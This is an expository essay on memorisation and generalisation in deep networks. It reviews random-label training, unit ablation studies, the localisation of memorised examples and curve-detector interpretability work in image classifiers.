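Zhang and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck". Nothing in the picture predicts the new label, so a network can only get it right by memorising that picture's label. With no penalty on the size of the weights, every network they tested learned more than 99 per cent of the random labels. A convolutional network with 1.6 million weights reached 100 per cent on the training images whether the labels were true or random. On held-back photographs, it scored 85.75 per cent after training on true labels and 9.78 per cent after training on random ones, which is no better than guessing.

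A larger network learned 95.20 per cent of about a million random labels on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The researchers had not adjusted its settings for this task. Networks could even learn labels for images made of random pixels.

Experimenters can also vary how much a network has to memorise. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each label with a random one with probability $p$, networks still learned the whole training set, and their error on held-back images rose steadily towards 90 per cent as $p$ approached 1. Some random labels match the original by chance. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that, with $K$ classes, the expected share of labels that change is $p - p/K$. Redrawing 80 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, therefore changes only about 72 per cent of all its labels. Morcos and colleagues instead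 shuffled the chosen labels among the images, which keeps the number of images per class the same.

These results rule out explaining generalisation by a network's design or size alone, because the same network generalises with one set of labels and fails to with another. Random labels were also not hard to learn, which counts against the reply, considered in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), that training can reach only a small and simple subset of the functions a network could compute. The difference has to lie in the solution that training finds, and Morcos and colleagues looked for it in how damage affects trained networks.

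### Why memorising might use more directions

They expected memorising networks to be easier to damage because these networks have to store more information than networks that learn a general rule. Random labels have no pattern that would shorten the list, so storing them for $n$ images and $k$ equally likely classes takes about $n \log_2 k$ bits, or roughly 3,300 bits for 1,000 images in ten classes. A rule that sorts the images correctly takes the same space however many images it covers. The memorising network should therefore use more of its capacity and, by extension, more directions in activation space. If so, disturbing a random direction is more likely to disturb something the network needs.

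Suppose a network has 1,000 units, of which a memorising version uses 600 and a rule-following version uses 100. If an experimenter removes ten units at random, the chance that all ten were unused is about $0.9^{10}$, or 35 per cent, for the rule-following network and about $0.4^{10}$, or one in 10,000, for the memorising one. Morcos and colleagues argue, roughly, that a memorising network has few units to spare, though their name for this property, "reliance on single directions", could suggest almost the opposite, that the network depends on a few crucial units.

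The inference from storing more information to being more fragile is weak, because a network can keep several copies of what it stores, and a network that uses only a few units may depend heavily on each. *Frivolous Units* (2019) therefore measured fragility and redundancy separately in hundreds of networks. It measured fragility by how many randomly chosen units could be removed before 20 per cent of the network's answers changed, and redundancy by how many more units there were than directions needed to capture nearly all of their activity.

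Some evidence also counts against the idea that a network that has learned a rule uses fewer units. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) followed small networks that first memorise their training data and only later generalise, and found that the share of inactive units fell as the networks began to generalise. Morcos and colleagues offer the argument only as a rough intuition, and their experiments do not depend on it.

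### Removing units in random order

Morcos and colleagues trained three kinds of network on data with different shares of shuffled labels. They used a network with two hidden layers for the handwritten digits of MNIST, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They counted an ImageNet answer as correct if the right class was among the network's five best guesses.

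They then fixed units at zero one at a time in random order, and recorded the accuracy as the share of removed units grew. For MNIST they removed units from all layers, and for the other two networks they removed only feature maps from the last three layers. They repeated this with ten random orders. They measured accuracy on the training images, because a network trained on random labels has no useful accuracy on new ones. Each curve therefore starts near 100 per cent and ends at the level of guessing, and the area under it is large if accuracy stays high until most units have been removed.

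In all three cases, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels, but a larger share of shuffled labels did not always make a network more fragile. The area under the curve also depends on the value at which the experimenter fixes the units. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) found that, in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, fixing units at their average sometimes did less damage than fixing them at zero.

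Removing units only tests directions that line up with single units. To test others, Morcos and colleagues added random noise to all units, in proportion to how much each unit's activation normally varies. This pushes the whole pattern of activity in a random direction. The memorising MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks were again clearly more sensitive. The result is therefore more general but less specific to individual units, since memorising networks are also fragile along directions that no single unit represents.

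### Predicting test accuracy without a test set

Shuffled labels force a network to memorise, so we might not learn much about ordinary training by comparing networks trained on shuffled and true labels. Morcos and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks of the same design on unmodified CIFAR-10. The five that generalised best lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that generalised worst. The 200 networks fell into clusters, separated by a jump in the area under the curve of accuracy against units removed. A larger area went with a smaller generalisation error between clusters and also within them.

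In a second experiment they trained 192 networks on CIFAR-10, two for each of 96 combinations of training settings. Ranking the networks by area under the ablation curve gave nearly the same order as ranking them by accuracy on new images (Spearman correlation 0.914). They also used the area to choose settings. They repeatedly drew 48 of the 96 combinations at random and picked the one with the largest area. Their pick was the best of the 48 in 13 per cent of draws, among the best five in 83 per cent and among the best ten in 98 per cent. Picking at random would have given about 2, 10 and 21 per cent.

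The area could also help to decide when to stop training. As an MNIST network trained, its area began to shrink at the same point at which its error on new images stopped following its error on the training images. Over the course of training, the area and the error on new images had a Spearman correlation of −0.728. (The text gives this figure in its discussion of the MNIST network, while the caption assigns it to a CIFAR-10 network.)

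These correlations are impressive, but differences in learning rate could explain them. The 200 networks had different random starting weights and saw the images in different orders. Morcos and colleagues also varied the learning rate, which sets how large each change to the weights is, to get a wide range of generalisation. In the experiment with 192 networks, they varied the learning rate and the number of images per training step. A high learning rate could make a network both generalise better and withstand damage better, without either causing the other. To test this, one would have to compare networks that share a learning rate, and they don't report that comparison.

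Kuhn, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, made this kind of comparison for a related measure. They removed weights instead of units, starting with the smallest, and defined a network's prunability as the smallest fraction of its weights it could keep without its training loss rising by more than 10 per cent. Across 324 networks trained on CIFAR-10, those that could lose more weights tended to generalise better. The Kendall correlation was 0.65, which means that ranking the networks by prunability gives the right order for about 82 per cent of pairs.

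They then calculated the correlation among networks that differed in one setting only. For comparison, they did the same with a measure based on margins, which are the distances between the training images and the boundaries at which the network's answer would change:

| Setting that differs | Prunability | Margins |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Depth | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Width | 0.16 | 0.07 |
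| Altered copies of training images | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Penalty on large weights | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Average of the five | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| All settings at once | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Most of the overall correlation for prunability comes from networks with different dropout rates, and two of the five settings show no correlation. A correlation of 0.22 means ordering about 61 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Kuhn and colleagues also estimated how much information prunability gives about generalisation once the training settings are known. The estimate was low enough that they thought a direct causal link less likely for prunability than for margins. Their results don't refute those of Morcos and colleagues, because they removed weights rather than units. But they show that a high correlation across a mixed collection of networks can shrink when the networks differ in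 only one respect, and the correlation of 0.914 comes from such a collection.

Schiff, Quanz and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves*, also measured damage curves, but they disturbed the images instead of removing units. They blended each training image $x$ with another image $x'$ to get $(1-\alpha)x + \alpha x'$ and recorded how accuracy fell as $\alpha$ rose towards 0.5. They also blended activations inside the network in the same way. On 550 networks from a public competition, statistics from these curves predicted the gap between training and test accuracy better than the winning entry on most of the eight tasks. Blending worked better than the random noise they also tried.

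The competition's score also counts only the information a measure adds to the training settings. Scores varied widely. For the same statistic and the same CIFAR-10 images, the score was 34.34 for one network design and 3.03 for another. So measuring how a network responds to damage can help predict its test accuracy, but the best kind of damage need not involve units, and how well the method works depends on the network.

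Morcos and colleagues tested their networks only on new samples of the kind the networks had trained on. Schiff and colleagues use their curves to measure how well a network handles rotated or shifted images, but the researcher has to specify the change in advance.

### Dropout and batch normalisation

Dropout is itself a kind of ablation that sets a random share of units to zero at each training step, so the network has to learn to work without them. Morcos and colleagues predicted that dropout would not remove the difference between memorising and generalising networks, because a memorising network could copy what one unit stores onto a few others. Training favours only as many copies as the network needs to withstand the usual share of missing units.

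To test this, they trained MNIST networks with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, on either true labels or completely random ones. When the share of units removed after training was no higher than the dropout rate, both kinds of network lost hardly any accuracy. When more units were removed, the networks trained on random labels soon collapsed, while those trained on true labels held up about equally well whatever their dropout rate. A test that removed only a small share of units would therefore not have distinguished a network that had learned the digits from one that had memorised random labels.

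Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations during training to a standard average and spread, had a broader effect. CIFAR-10 networks trained with it were consistently more robust to the removal of feature maps than those trained without it. Their feature maps were also less class-selective but carried more mutual information about the class, which suggests that each map responded to several classes in an informative way. This led Morcos and colleagues to suspect that highly selective units might harm a network. However, batch normalisation also changes much else in a network, and later researchers tested this suspicion by changing selectivity directly during training.

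### Selective units and the damage from removing them

Experimenters draw an ablation curve by removing units in random order, which does not require knowing what any unit responds to. Even if the curve predicts generalisation well, it therefore does not support the idea that unit descriptions explain generalisation.

The class selectivity index does describe responses, and Morcos and colleagues tested it separately. In networks trained on true labels, they removed one unit at a time and compared the rise in error on new images with the unit's selectivity. In the MNIST network, the Spearman correlation was 0.095, so selective units were hardly more important than others, and removing many of the highly selective ones made almost no difference. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, selective feature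 maps again mattered no more than the rest. The results were similar when they used mutual information instead of the selectivity index.

The negative correlation for CIFAR-10 may be partly an effect of depth rather than evidence that selectivity is a bad sign. Selectivity rises from early to late layers, and removing a unit from an early layer does more damage, so pooling all layers would give a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and late layers, where the selective units are, showed no relationship.

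Removing units one at a time also underestimates the importance of any unit whose information is also carried by others. The damage was averaged over all classes, which can hide large damage to one class. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (Barrett, Morcos and Macke, 2018) reports a weak relationship between a unit's selectivity and the damage its removal does to the most affected class.

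Barrett and colleagues add that the summed size of a feature map's weights is among the best known signs of its importance. This sum also does not measure what the unit responds to. Morcos and colleagues had compared it with selectivity and found no correlation in the ImageNet network and a negative one in the CIFAR-10 network. However, the 2018 work on information-ordered ablation found that none of its proposed measures of importance was a good guide to performance in networks whose units use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU.

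Morcos and Barrett (2018) overstated their result in their popular account, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*. They wrote that easily interpretable neurons, such as "cat neurons", are no more important than confusing ones. But they had sorted units by class selectivity, so a unit that responds to curves would have counted as confusing because its selectivity is low, even though its response is easy to describe. The technical paper is more careful on this point.

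So a unit's preference for one class is a poor guide to how much a network's average accuracy depends on that unit. This undermines the habit of assuming that the most class-selective units matter most to accuracy. It leaves open whether better descriptions, or descriptions of all units together, would explain how the network treats new images.

### Whether memorised examples sit in a few units

Ablation curves measure memorisation across the whole network. If particular units stored particular memorised examples, it might be possible to find and remove those units instead. Several researchers had attributed memorisation to a network's last layers. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, using networks trained on data with 10 per cent of the labels wrong.

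Researchers took a network that had memorised wrong labels for some of its training images, reset one layer to its starting weights, and retrained it on correctly labelled images only, with the other layers fixed. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the reset layer had not been retrained on those images. The other layers must have contained enough information to reproduce the wrong labels, so no single one of these layers was needed to store them. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), which studied 12 language classification tasks, notes that researchers disagree about which layers memorise, perhaps because they use different set-ups and definitions.

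For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled CIFAR-10 images, Maini and colleagues then removed units one at a time until the network's answer changed. At each step they chose the unit whose removal would most disturb the answer to that image while disturbing the answers to other images as little as possible. This took 5.1 units on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. The units lay in several layers, which were much the same for both kinds of image. Removing the units for a mislabelled image did less harm to accuracy on the rest of the training set, leaving it about 10 per cent higher than removing those for a correctly labelled image.

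Maini and colleagues conclude that a small number of units, spread over the network, is responsible for memorising an example. But the difference between 5 and 16 units could instead reflect how narrowly the network favours the wrong label. A frog labelled "truck" still looks like a frog, so whatever the network has learned about frogs pushes its answer towards "frog". The memorised label has to overcome this push, so a small disturbance may be enough to tip the answer back. For a correctly labelled frog, everything pushes towards "frog", so changing the answer may take a larger disturbance.

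Their own measurements fit this reading. For most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels, the weight changes that would have helped with mislabelled images pointed in almost the opposite direction to those that would have helped with the others. Whatever its explanation, the count is useful for finding errors in data. An image is probably mislabelled if the network's answer changes after only a few removals, and this test performed about as well as existing methods.

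It is also possible to make memorisation sit in chosen units. In what Maini and colleagues call example-tied dropout, some units are always active during training, while each of the others is active only when the network sees the particular images assigned to it. After training, the experimenter switches off all the assigned units. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, before and after this step (SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers):

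| Data set | Mislabelled training images | Correctly labelled training images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

The network forgets nearly all the wrong labels and does slightly better on new images. It also forgets some labels that had not been changed, mostly those of images that are unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled in the original data. We know what certain units are for here because the training procedure assigned them that role, and removing them changes generalisation as expected. A network trained with ordinary dropout at a comparable rate still gave 99.5 per cent of the mislabelled images their wrong labels, and it had no separate group of units to switch off.

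Researchers can also discourage memorisation without identifying which units are responsible for it. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) adds an output that predicts random labels and uses that output's accuracy to measure how much the network memorises. When 10 per cent of the labels in ImageNet training data were wrong, penalising this accuracy made the network learn fewer of the wrong labels. Its accuracy on correctly labelled images stayed high, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed.

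### Rules underneath the memorised labels

A single network can both memorise and find structure, although the argument about description length contrasts networks that do one with networks that do the other. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that training on random labels can help a network learn a new task later, because the network picks up properties of the images themselves. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports that Ketha and Ramaswamy found that networks which memorise shuffled labels can keep information in their internal layers that supports generalisation to the true labels. Such a network would fail a test on new images even though its internal layers hold some of the information needed to pass.

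In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) asked whether the units that carry a rule can be separated from those that carry the exceptions. Their networks, which had one hidden layer, learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. In some training sets, 80 per cent of the answers were wrong. The networks learned the wrong answers and often failed on new sums.

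For this task, theory gives a good idea of what a solution looks like. Each unit has a weight for every possible number, and in a network that has learned the rule, these weights rise and fall in a regular wave. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each unit's weights and deleted the rest. The network then solved new sums almost perfectly, even when 80 per cent of the training answers had been wrong, so it had learned the rule, but the memorised answers had masked it. The deleted part still reproduced many of the wrong answers but contributed little to solving new sums.

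They then tried to get the same result by selecting whole units. They scored each unit by the largest contribution it could make to the output,

$$\text{strength} = \|w\|_\infty \,\phi\big(\|u\|_\infty + \|v\|_\infty\big)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are its weights from the first and second number, $w$ its weights to the possible answers, $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ the largest absolute value in a list, and $\phi$ the unit's function, such as ReLU. They ranked the units by strength and kept as many of the strongest as gave the best accuracy on a separate set of correct sums. In wide networks, this group did not overlap with the group of weak units that was sufficient to reproduce the wrong answers, which looks like a clean division of labour.

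Yet keeping only the first group helped much less than filtering the waves. Selecting units by how wave-like their weights are worked no better, even though this criterion uses the known solution. Filtering is not a general method, because it requires knowing the rule and nobody knows the rule for photographs, but it shows how much the selection of units missed. When Liu and Lu filtered only the selected units, the network still did much worse than when they filtered all of them, so the discarded units must also have carried part of the rule.

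## Bed detectors and curve detectors in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over all classes, which can hide a large drop in a single class. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) therefore recorded the drop for each class separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. Their main results come from AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of 1.6 million photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They removed one unit at a time and tested the network on 200 new photographs of each kind.

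### Damage to a few classes

In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, one unit responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on "youth hostel" fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on "bedroom" by 15. The overall drop is small because each class makes up 1/365 of the test, so even going from recognising every youth hostel to recognising none would lower overall accuracy by only 0.27 points. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms lower it by 0.06 and 0.04 points, which together account for about half of the overall change.

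Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points and also reduced it on "fountain" and "hot spring". In a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, a unit that responds to trade signs on white backgrounds mattered for "ambulance", "tow truck" and "pop bottle", which have little else in common. More than half of the units in the scene network's last convolutional layer lowered accuracy on some class by over 10 points when removed, although removing any one of them changed overall accuracy by less than 1 point.

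Zhou and colleagues also found that removing highly selective units from their network lowered average accuracy less than removing other units did. But it lowered accuracy more for the worst-hit class, and they describe this relationship as particularly strong.

### How much chance could produce

The worst-hit of 365 classes will show some loss even if a unit has no special role, because the researcher is picking the largest of 365 noisy numbers. A loss of 10 points corresponds to only 20 photographs.

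This would be a serious problem if Zhou and colleagues had used new photographs after each removal. For a class with an accuracy of about 50 per cent, the standard deviation is 3.5 points for a score on 200 photographs and 5 points for the difference between two such scores. The largest of 365 independent, normally distributed values is typically about 2.9 standard deviations above the average. The worst-hit class would therefore seem to lose about 15 points even if the removal had no effect.

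However, they used the same photographs before and after, so only photographs on which the network switches between right and wrong can add noise. Suppose that removing a unit switches a share $q$ of photographs from right to wrong and an equal share from wrong to right, regardless of class. The loss in the worst-hit class is then typically about

$$2.9\sqrt{\frac{2q}{200}}$$

With $q = 0.05$, this is 6.5 points. Chance would produce a 10-point loss only if $q$ were about 0.12, meaning that removing one unit switched nearly a quarter of all photographs. Random switching would also make some classes gain about as much as others lose, but Zhou and colleagues found only slight gains, in classes with no sensible connection to the unit. Some units just above the 10-point line may be there by chance, but the bed unit's 23 points amount to 46 photographs, and the classes harmed by its removal are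 ones in which beds matter.

Zhou and colleagues also compared removing a unit with removing a random direction. To remove a random direction, they rotated the layer's activations at random, set one of the rotated coordinates to zero, and rotated everything back. The rotations cancel out, so any damage comes from losing that one direction. Removing a unit usually did more damage to the worst-hit class, both in AlexNet and in the more recent ResNet18. The worst-hit class was chosen from the same 365 classes in both cases, which is further evidence that the losses from removing units are not just a result of that choice. *Network Dissection* (2017) had already found that units match human concepts more closely than random directions do.

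The rotation test has two weaknesses. Random directions each mix all the units in the layer, so they are all about equally active, whereas some units are far more active than others. The most damaging units may therefore do more harm than random directions partly because they are more active. The test also compares units only with random directions, and a direction chosen because it represents beds might matter more to recognising bedrooms than the bed unit does.

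### From a description to the damaged class

A description of a unit is more useful if it predicts which class the network will recognise less accurately when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues tested this with five AlexNets trained from different random initial weights. For each unit in the last convolutional layer, they recorded how well its activity overlapped with each of 1,198 concepts, such as "bed". They then fitted a simple classifier to the units of three networks and used it to predict which class would lose the most accuracy when each unit in the other two was removed.

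The prediction from concepts was right for 38.7 per cent of units, compared with 38.1 per cent using class selectivity and 39.1 per cent combining several measures. If each network has AlexNet's usual 256 units in this layer, these scores differ by at most five units out of 512. Guessing evenly among 365 classes would be right for about 0.3 per cent of units, though always naming a class that is often the worst affected would do better. So what a unit responds to helps predict which photographs the network will get wrong without it, and the relationship learned from some networks also holds in others. The prediction still fails for about six units in ten. Some of these failures are unavoidable, because chance can decide which of several classes is worst affected.

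### Twenty units for a ski resort

Several units usually contribute to recognising one class. Zhou and colleagues repeatedly removed whichever unit would most reduce accuracy on a given class. Accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points after five removals and more than 40 after ten, while removing random units made almost no difference. But the researchers appear to have chosen the units using the same photographs on which they measured the drop, which would exaggerate it.

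Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, avoided this problem by ranking units on training photographs and measuring the damage on different photographs. They studied VGG-16, a deeper classifier trained on the same 365 kinds of scene, with 512 units in its last convolutional layer. The four units that matter most for recognising "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

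They scored each class on a balanced yes-or-no test, in which the network has to tell ski resorts from all other scenes and guessing gives 50 per cent. The table also shows accuracy on the full 365-way test, where guessing gives 0.27 per cent:

| Units removed | Ski resort or not (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important to ski resorts | 64.0 | not given |
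| The 20 most important to ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The result was similar for the other scenes. Removing a class's 20 most important units lowered its score to 53.0 per cent on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

The second of these results is weaker than it looks, because the yes-or-no test gives little weight to false alarms. A network that labelled 90 per cent of ski resorts and a third of all other scenes "ski resort" would score 78 per cent, although most of the photographs it gave that label would show something else. The first result is harder to dismiss. The 492 remaining units evidently don't provide a backup for the missing 20, at least not one that the later layers use without retraining.

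Bau and colleagues also found that the units that best match a concept tend to be important to many classes, while units important to one class or none are less interpretable. Snow, for example, can help identify many kinds of scene. A search for units that respond to only one class would therefore miss some of the units that are easiest to describe.

### Unfamiliar photographs

These ablations use new photographs of the same kinds of scene, so they test only the least demanding kind of generalisation. Two further results from Bau and colleagues concern more demanding kinds. One unit in VGG-16 responds to aeroplanes, although the training labels named only scenes such as "runway" and "hangar". They tested this unit on ImageNet, whose photographs and classes the network had never seen. A simple threshold on the unit's activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy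 of 85.6 per cent.

The description "aeroplane" therefore still applies on a different data set. It is loose, however, because only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. If the errors are evenly divided between missed aeroplanes and false alarms, about 99 in 100 photographs above the threshold do not show an aeroplane.

The other result comes from adversarial attacks, which change an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas became active where the picture contained none of these things. Across 1,000 attacked photographs, the units whose activity changed most were those important to the original class or the wrong one.

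The unit is active on these images even though they contain no bed, so the description "beds" is false here. But the unit still affects later layers in the same way, which explains why the network answers "bedroom". A researcher who knew the unit only from ordinary photographs could explain the mistake after seeing the activations but could not have predicted it from the picture.

Even on ordinary photographs, a unit may respond to the right objects and still fail in new conditions. *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020) considers a network that must recognise a car, such as a Ford Thunderbird, from angles missing from its training images of that car. A unit selective for the Thunderbird helps only if it also responds nearly equally from every angle. The paper therefore scores a unit by the geometric mean of its selectivity and its invariance,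 so a selectivity of 0.9 and an invariance of 0.1 give a score of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$. The photographs that activate a unit most show mainly what it is selective for, and they can all come from familiar angles.

### Accuracy without specialised units

Knowing which photographs depend on the bed unit doesn't explain why the network can recognise new bedrooms. Zhou and colleagues trained another version of AlexNet with batch normalisation and found that single units carried less information about particular classes, but the network was about as accurate as the version without it. Applying dropout to whole feature maps in the last convolutional layer reduced the damage from removing single units much further. It left far fewer units that matched a concept and lowered accuracy by 2 points. Units in the preceding layer became more specialised, which partly made up for the change. A network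 can evidently recognise new bedrooms nearly as well when the information about beds is spread over many units.

Further training can also make up for lost units. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed up to 80 per cent of the feature maps in one layer of VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, and then continued training. The network recovered most of its lost accuracy almost at once. A trained network could therefore have relied on units other than the ones it uses.

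Another limitation is that Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues removed units only from networks that generalise, whereas Morcos and colleagues could compare networks trained on true labels with networks that memorised shuffled ones. A memorising network might also have units that matter far more to one label than to others. Damage to a few classes is therefore good evidence about which units a network uses for which classes, but much weaker evidence about why it generalises to new photographs.

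### Comparing units within a layer

Pooling early and late layers already seemed to explain part of the negative correlation that Morcos and colleagues found between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it. In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, a version of the work on information-ordered ablation, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) examined the same effect by removing many units at once, which makes redundancy less able to hide the damage. They ranked units by how much each one's activity reveals about the class.

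When all the units of a network were ranked together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing units at random. When each layer was ranked separately, removing the most informative units generally did the most damage, at least in networks that use ReLU. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. In a made-up example, two units in an early layer have information scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them causes losses of 5 and 6 points. Two units in a late layer have scores of 0.5 and 0.6, and removing them causes losses of 1 and 2 points. Within each layer, removing the more informative unit does more damage, but across all four units, higher scores go with less damage.

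Early layers matter so much because later layers build on their output. A unit that responds to a stroke or an edge reveals little about the class, but removing many such units degrades the input to every later layer. In very small networks, removing even one unit can have this effect. When Meyes and colleagues removed one of the 20 units in the first hidden layer of a network for handwritten digits, overall accuracy fell by 44.5 points. Accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 fell by more than 80 points.

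Amjad and colleagues also show that a set of units can be sufficient for full accuracy without being necessary for the network to work. In one layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, they had to remove about 250 of the most informative units before the network stopped working, but 100 of those units were enough for full accuracy. Units can also be informative only in combination. If the class is "yes" exactly when one of two units is active and the other is not, and each is active half the time independently of the other, neither unit alone provides any information about the class. Together they determine it, which no measure that takes units one at a time can detect.

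In early layers, then, class selectivity is a poor test of whether a unit's response matters. Selectivity for a feature that can appear in any class is a more suitable one. Ukita (2018) studied one such feature, edge orientation, in *Causal importance of orientation selectivity for generalization in image recognition*. According to Amjad and colleagues, removing orientation-selective feature maps from early layers did more damage than removing unselective ones, while removing feature maps from deeper layers had little overall effect. These ablations are evidence that some units that respond to a clearly describable feature, but are not selective for any class, matter to overall accuracy.

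### Curve detectors

Curve detectors respond to more complex features than edge detectors do, and they are among the most thoroughly studied units. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe a group of them in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Each responds to curves in a particular orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. Some researchers doubted that such units really detected curves, partly because of evidence that image classifiers rely mostly on texture. More recently, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) tested networks by suppressing one kind of cue at a time and found that they were sensitive mainly to local shape, although modern training methods can reduce this sensitivity.

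The case for calling these units curve detectors begins with photographs. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) concentrates on one unit, which is active in about 11 per cent of cases. Many of the images that activate it most show clocks, so a researcher who saw only those images might call it a clock unit. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing another way and images with no curve. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves.

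Weak activations are far more common, however, and their causes are less clear. Cammarata and colleagues estimate that curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the unit's total activity when each activation is weighted by its size and frequency. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Some images labelled as having no curve turned out to contain faint curves.

Researchers took images that strongly activate one curve unit and rotated them step by step. Plotting activation against angle gives a tuning curve, here a smooth bump around the unit's preferred orientation. As the unit's activation falls, the unit for the next orientation becomes more active. This is difficult to explain if the two units respond to different objects, such as clocks and bicycle wheels.

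The researchers also drew artificial curves, varying their radius, orientation and colour. Some of these drawings activated the unit up to 24 standard deviations more than the average photograph did. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles activated the unit less than curves, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corners. But some barely visible changes to a drawing moved the activation by several standard deviations. "Curves in this orientation" therefore describes the unit's general behaviour well but doesn't reliably predict its exact response.

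### Reading the weights

All of this evidence comes from inputs that somebody chose to try. Olah and colleagues also looked at the unit's input weights. The unit gets its input mainly from simpler curve and line detectors in the previous layer. Each connection between two feature maps is a 5-by-5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. When an early curve detector and a later one prefer the same orientation, the positive weights between them lie along a curve, so the later unit becomes active when short pieces of curve appear in the right places. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights at those places. Later units that prefer other orientations have the same pattern of weights, rotated to match.

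These weights are informative about untested inputs because the network uses the same weights for every input. The activations that reach the unit have passed through ReLU, so none is negative, and only earlier units with positive weights can make this one more active. Those units are therefore all the possible causes one layer back, for any image. The images that activate a unit most show only which of these causes occurred in the data.

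From the clock unit's top images, one might predict that it responds to a digital clock and not to a bend in a road. Its weights support the opposite prediction, because the large positive ones are on inputs that detect pieces of curve. Examining weights could also help with the translation unit that Lee and colleagues imagine, where no familiar sentence can settle whether it responds to doctors or to men. The weights might show that the unit gets its input from earlier units for job titles and not from units for gender, but only if the earlier layers represent the two separately.

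The argument has gaps even for curves. Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. Together, 200 earlier units with weights of 0.01 contribute as much as one unit with a weight of 2, if all are equally active. An unusual image that activated many of them at once might activate the curve unit without containing a curve. The grids in their paper also combine two successive sets of weights and ignore the ReLU between them, so the grids only approximate what the network computes. Knowing the causes one layer back helps only if the descriptions of those earlier units also hold on the new image. Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors partly because researchers can follow their connections back through a few layers to the pixels.

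A stricter test is to build the unit from its description. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of a small network by hand, using the algorithm they had inferred from InceptionV1, and showed both networks the same drawn curves. The hand-set units responded approximately as the trained ones did across a range of radii and orientations. If the description had left out something essential to how the unit responds to curves, the hand-set units should have failed on some of these drawings. The agreement is weaker evidence about other inputs, such as a photograph of fur, where the weights left out of the description might matter more.

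### From curves to objects

Curve detectors are several layers before the network's output. Olah and colleagues found that the next layer uses them to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, which makes it plausible that curves help the network recognise new objects. But explaining how a unit detects curves doesn't show how much accuracy on new photographs depends on them, or why training produced a rule that works beyond the training set. By contrast, Zhou and colleagues measured what the network loses without the bed unit, but they identified what the unit responds to from images and overlap scores, not from its weights.

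Closing the gap means following weights through later layers, where Olah and colleagues had mixed success. They traced a group of dog-head units in which one pathway detects heads facing left and another detects heads facing right. The two pathways suppress each other, then feed units that respond to both directions. These weights explain how the network achieves some of the invariance needed to recognise dogs from new angles. However, one unit in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relationships, and nobody can interpret the weight without separating them.

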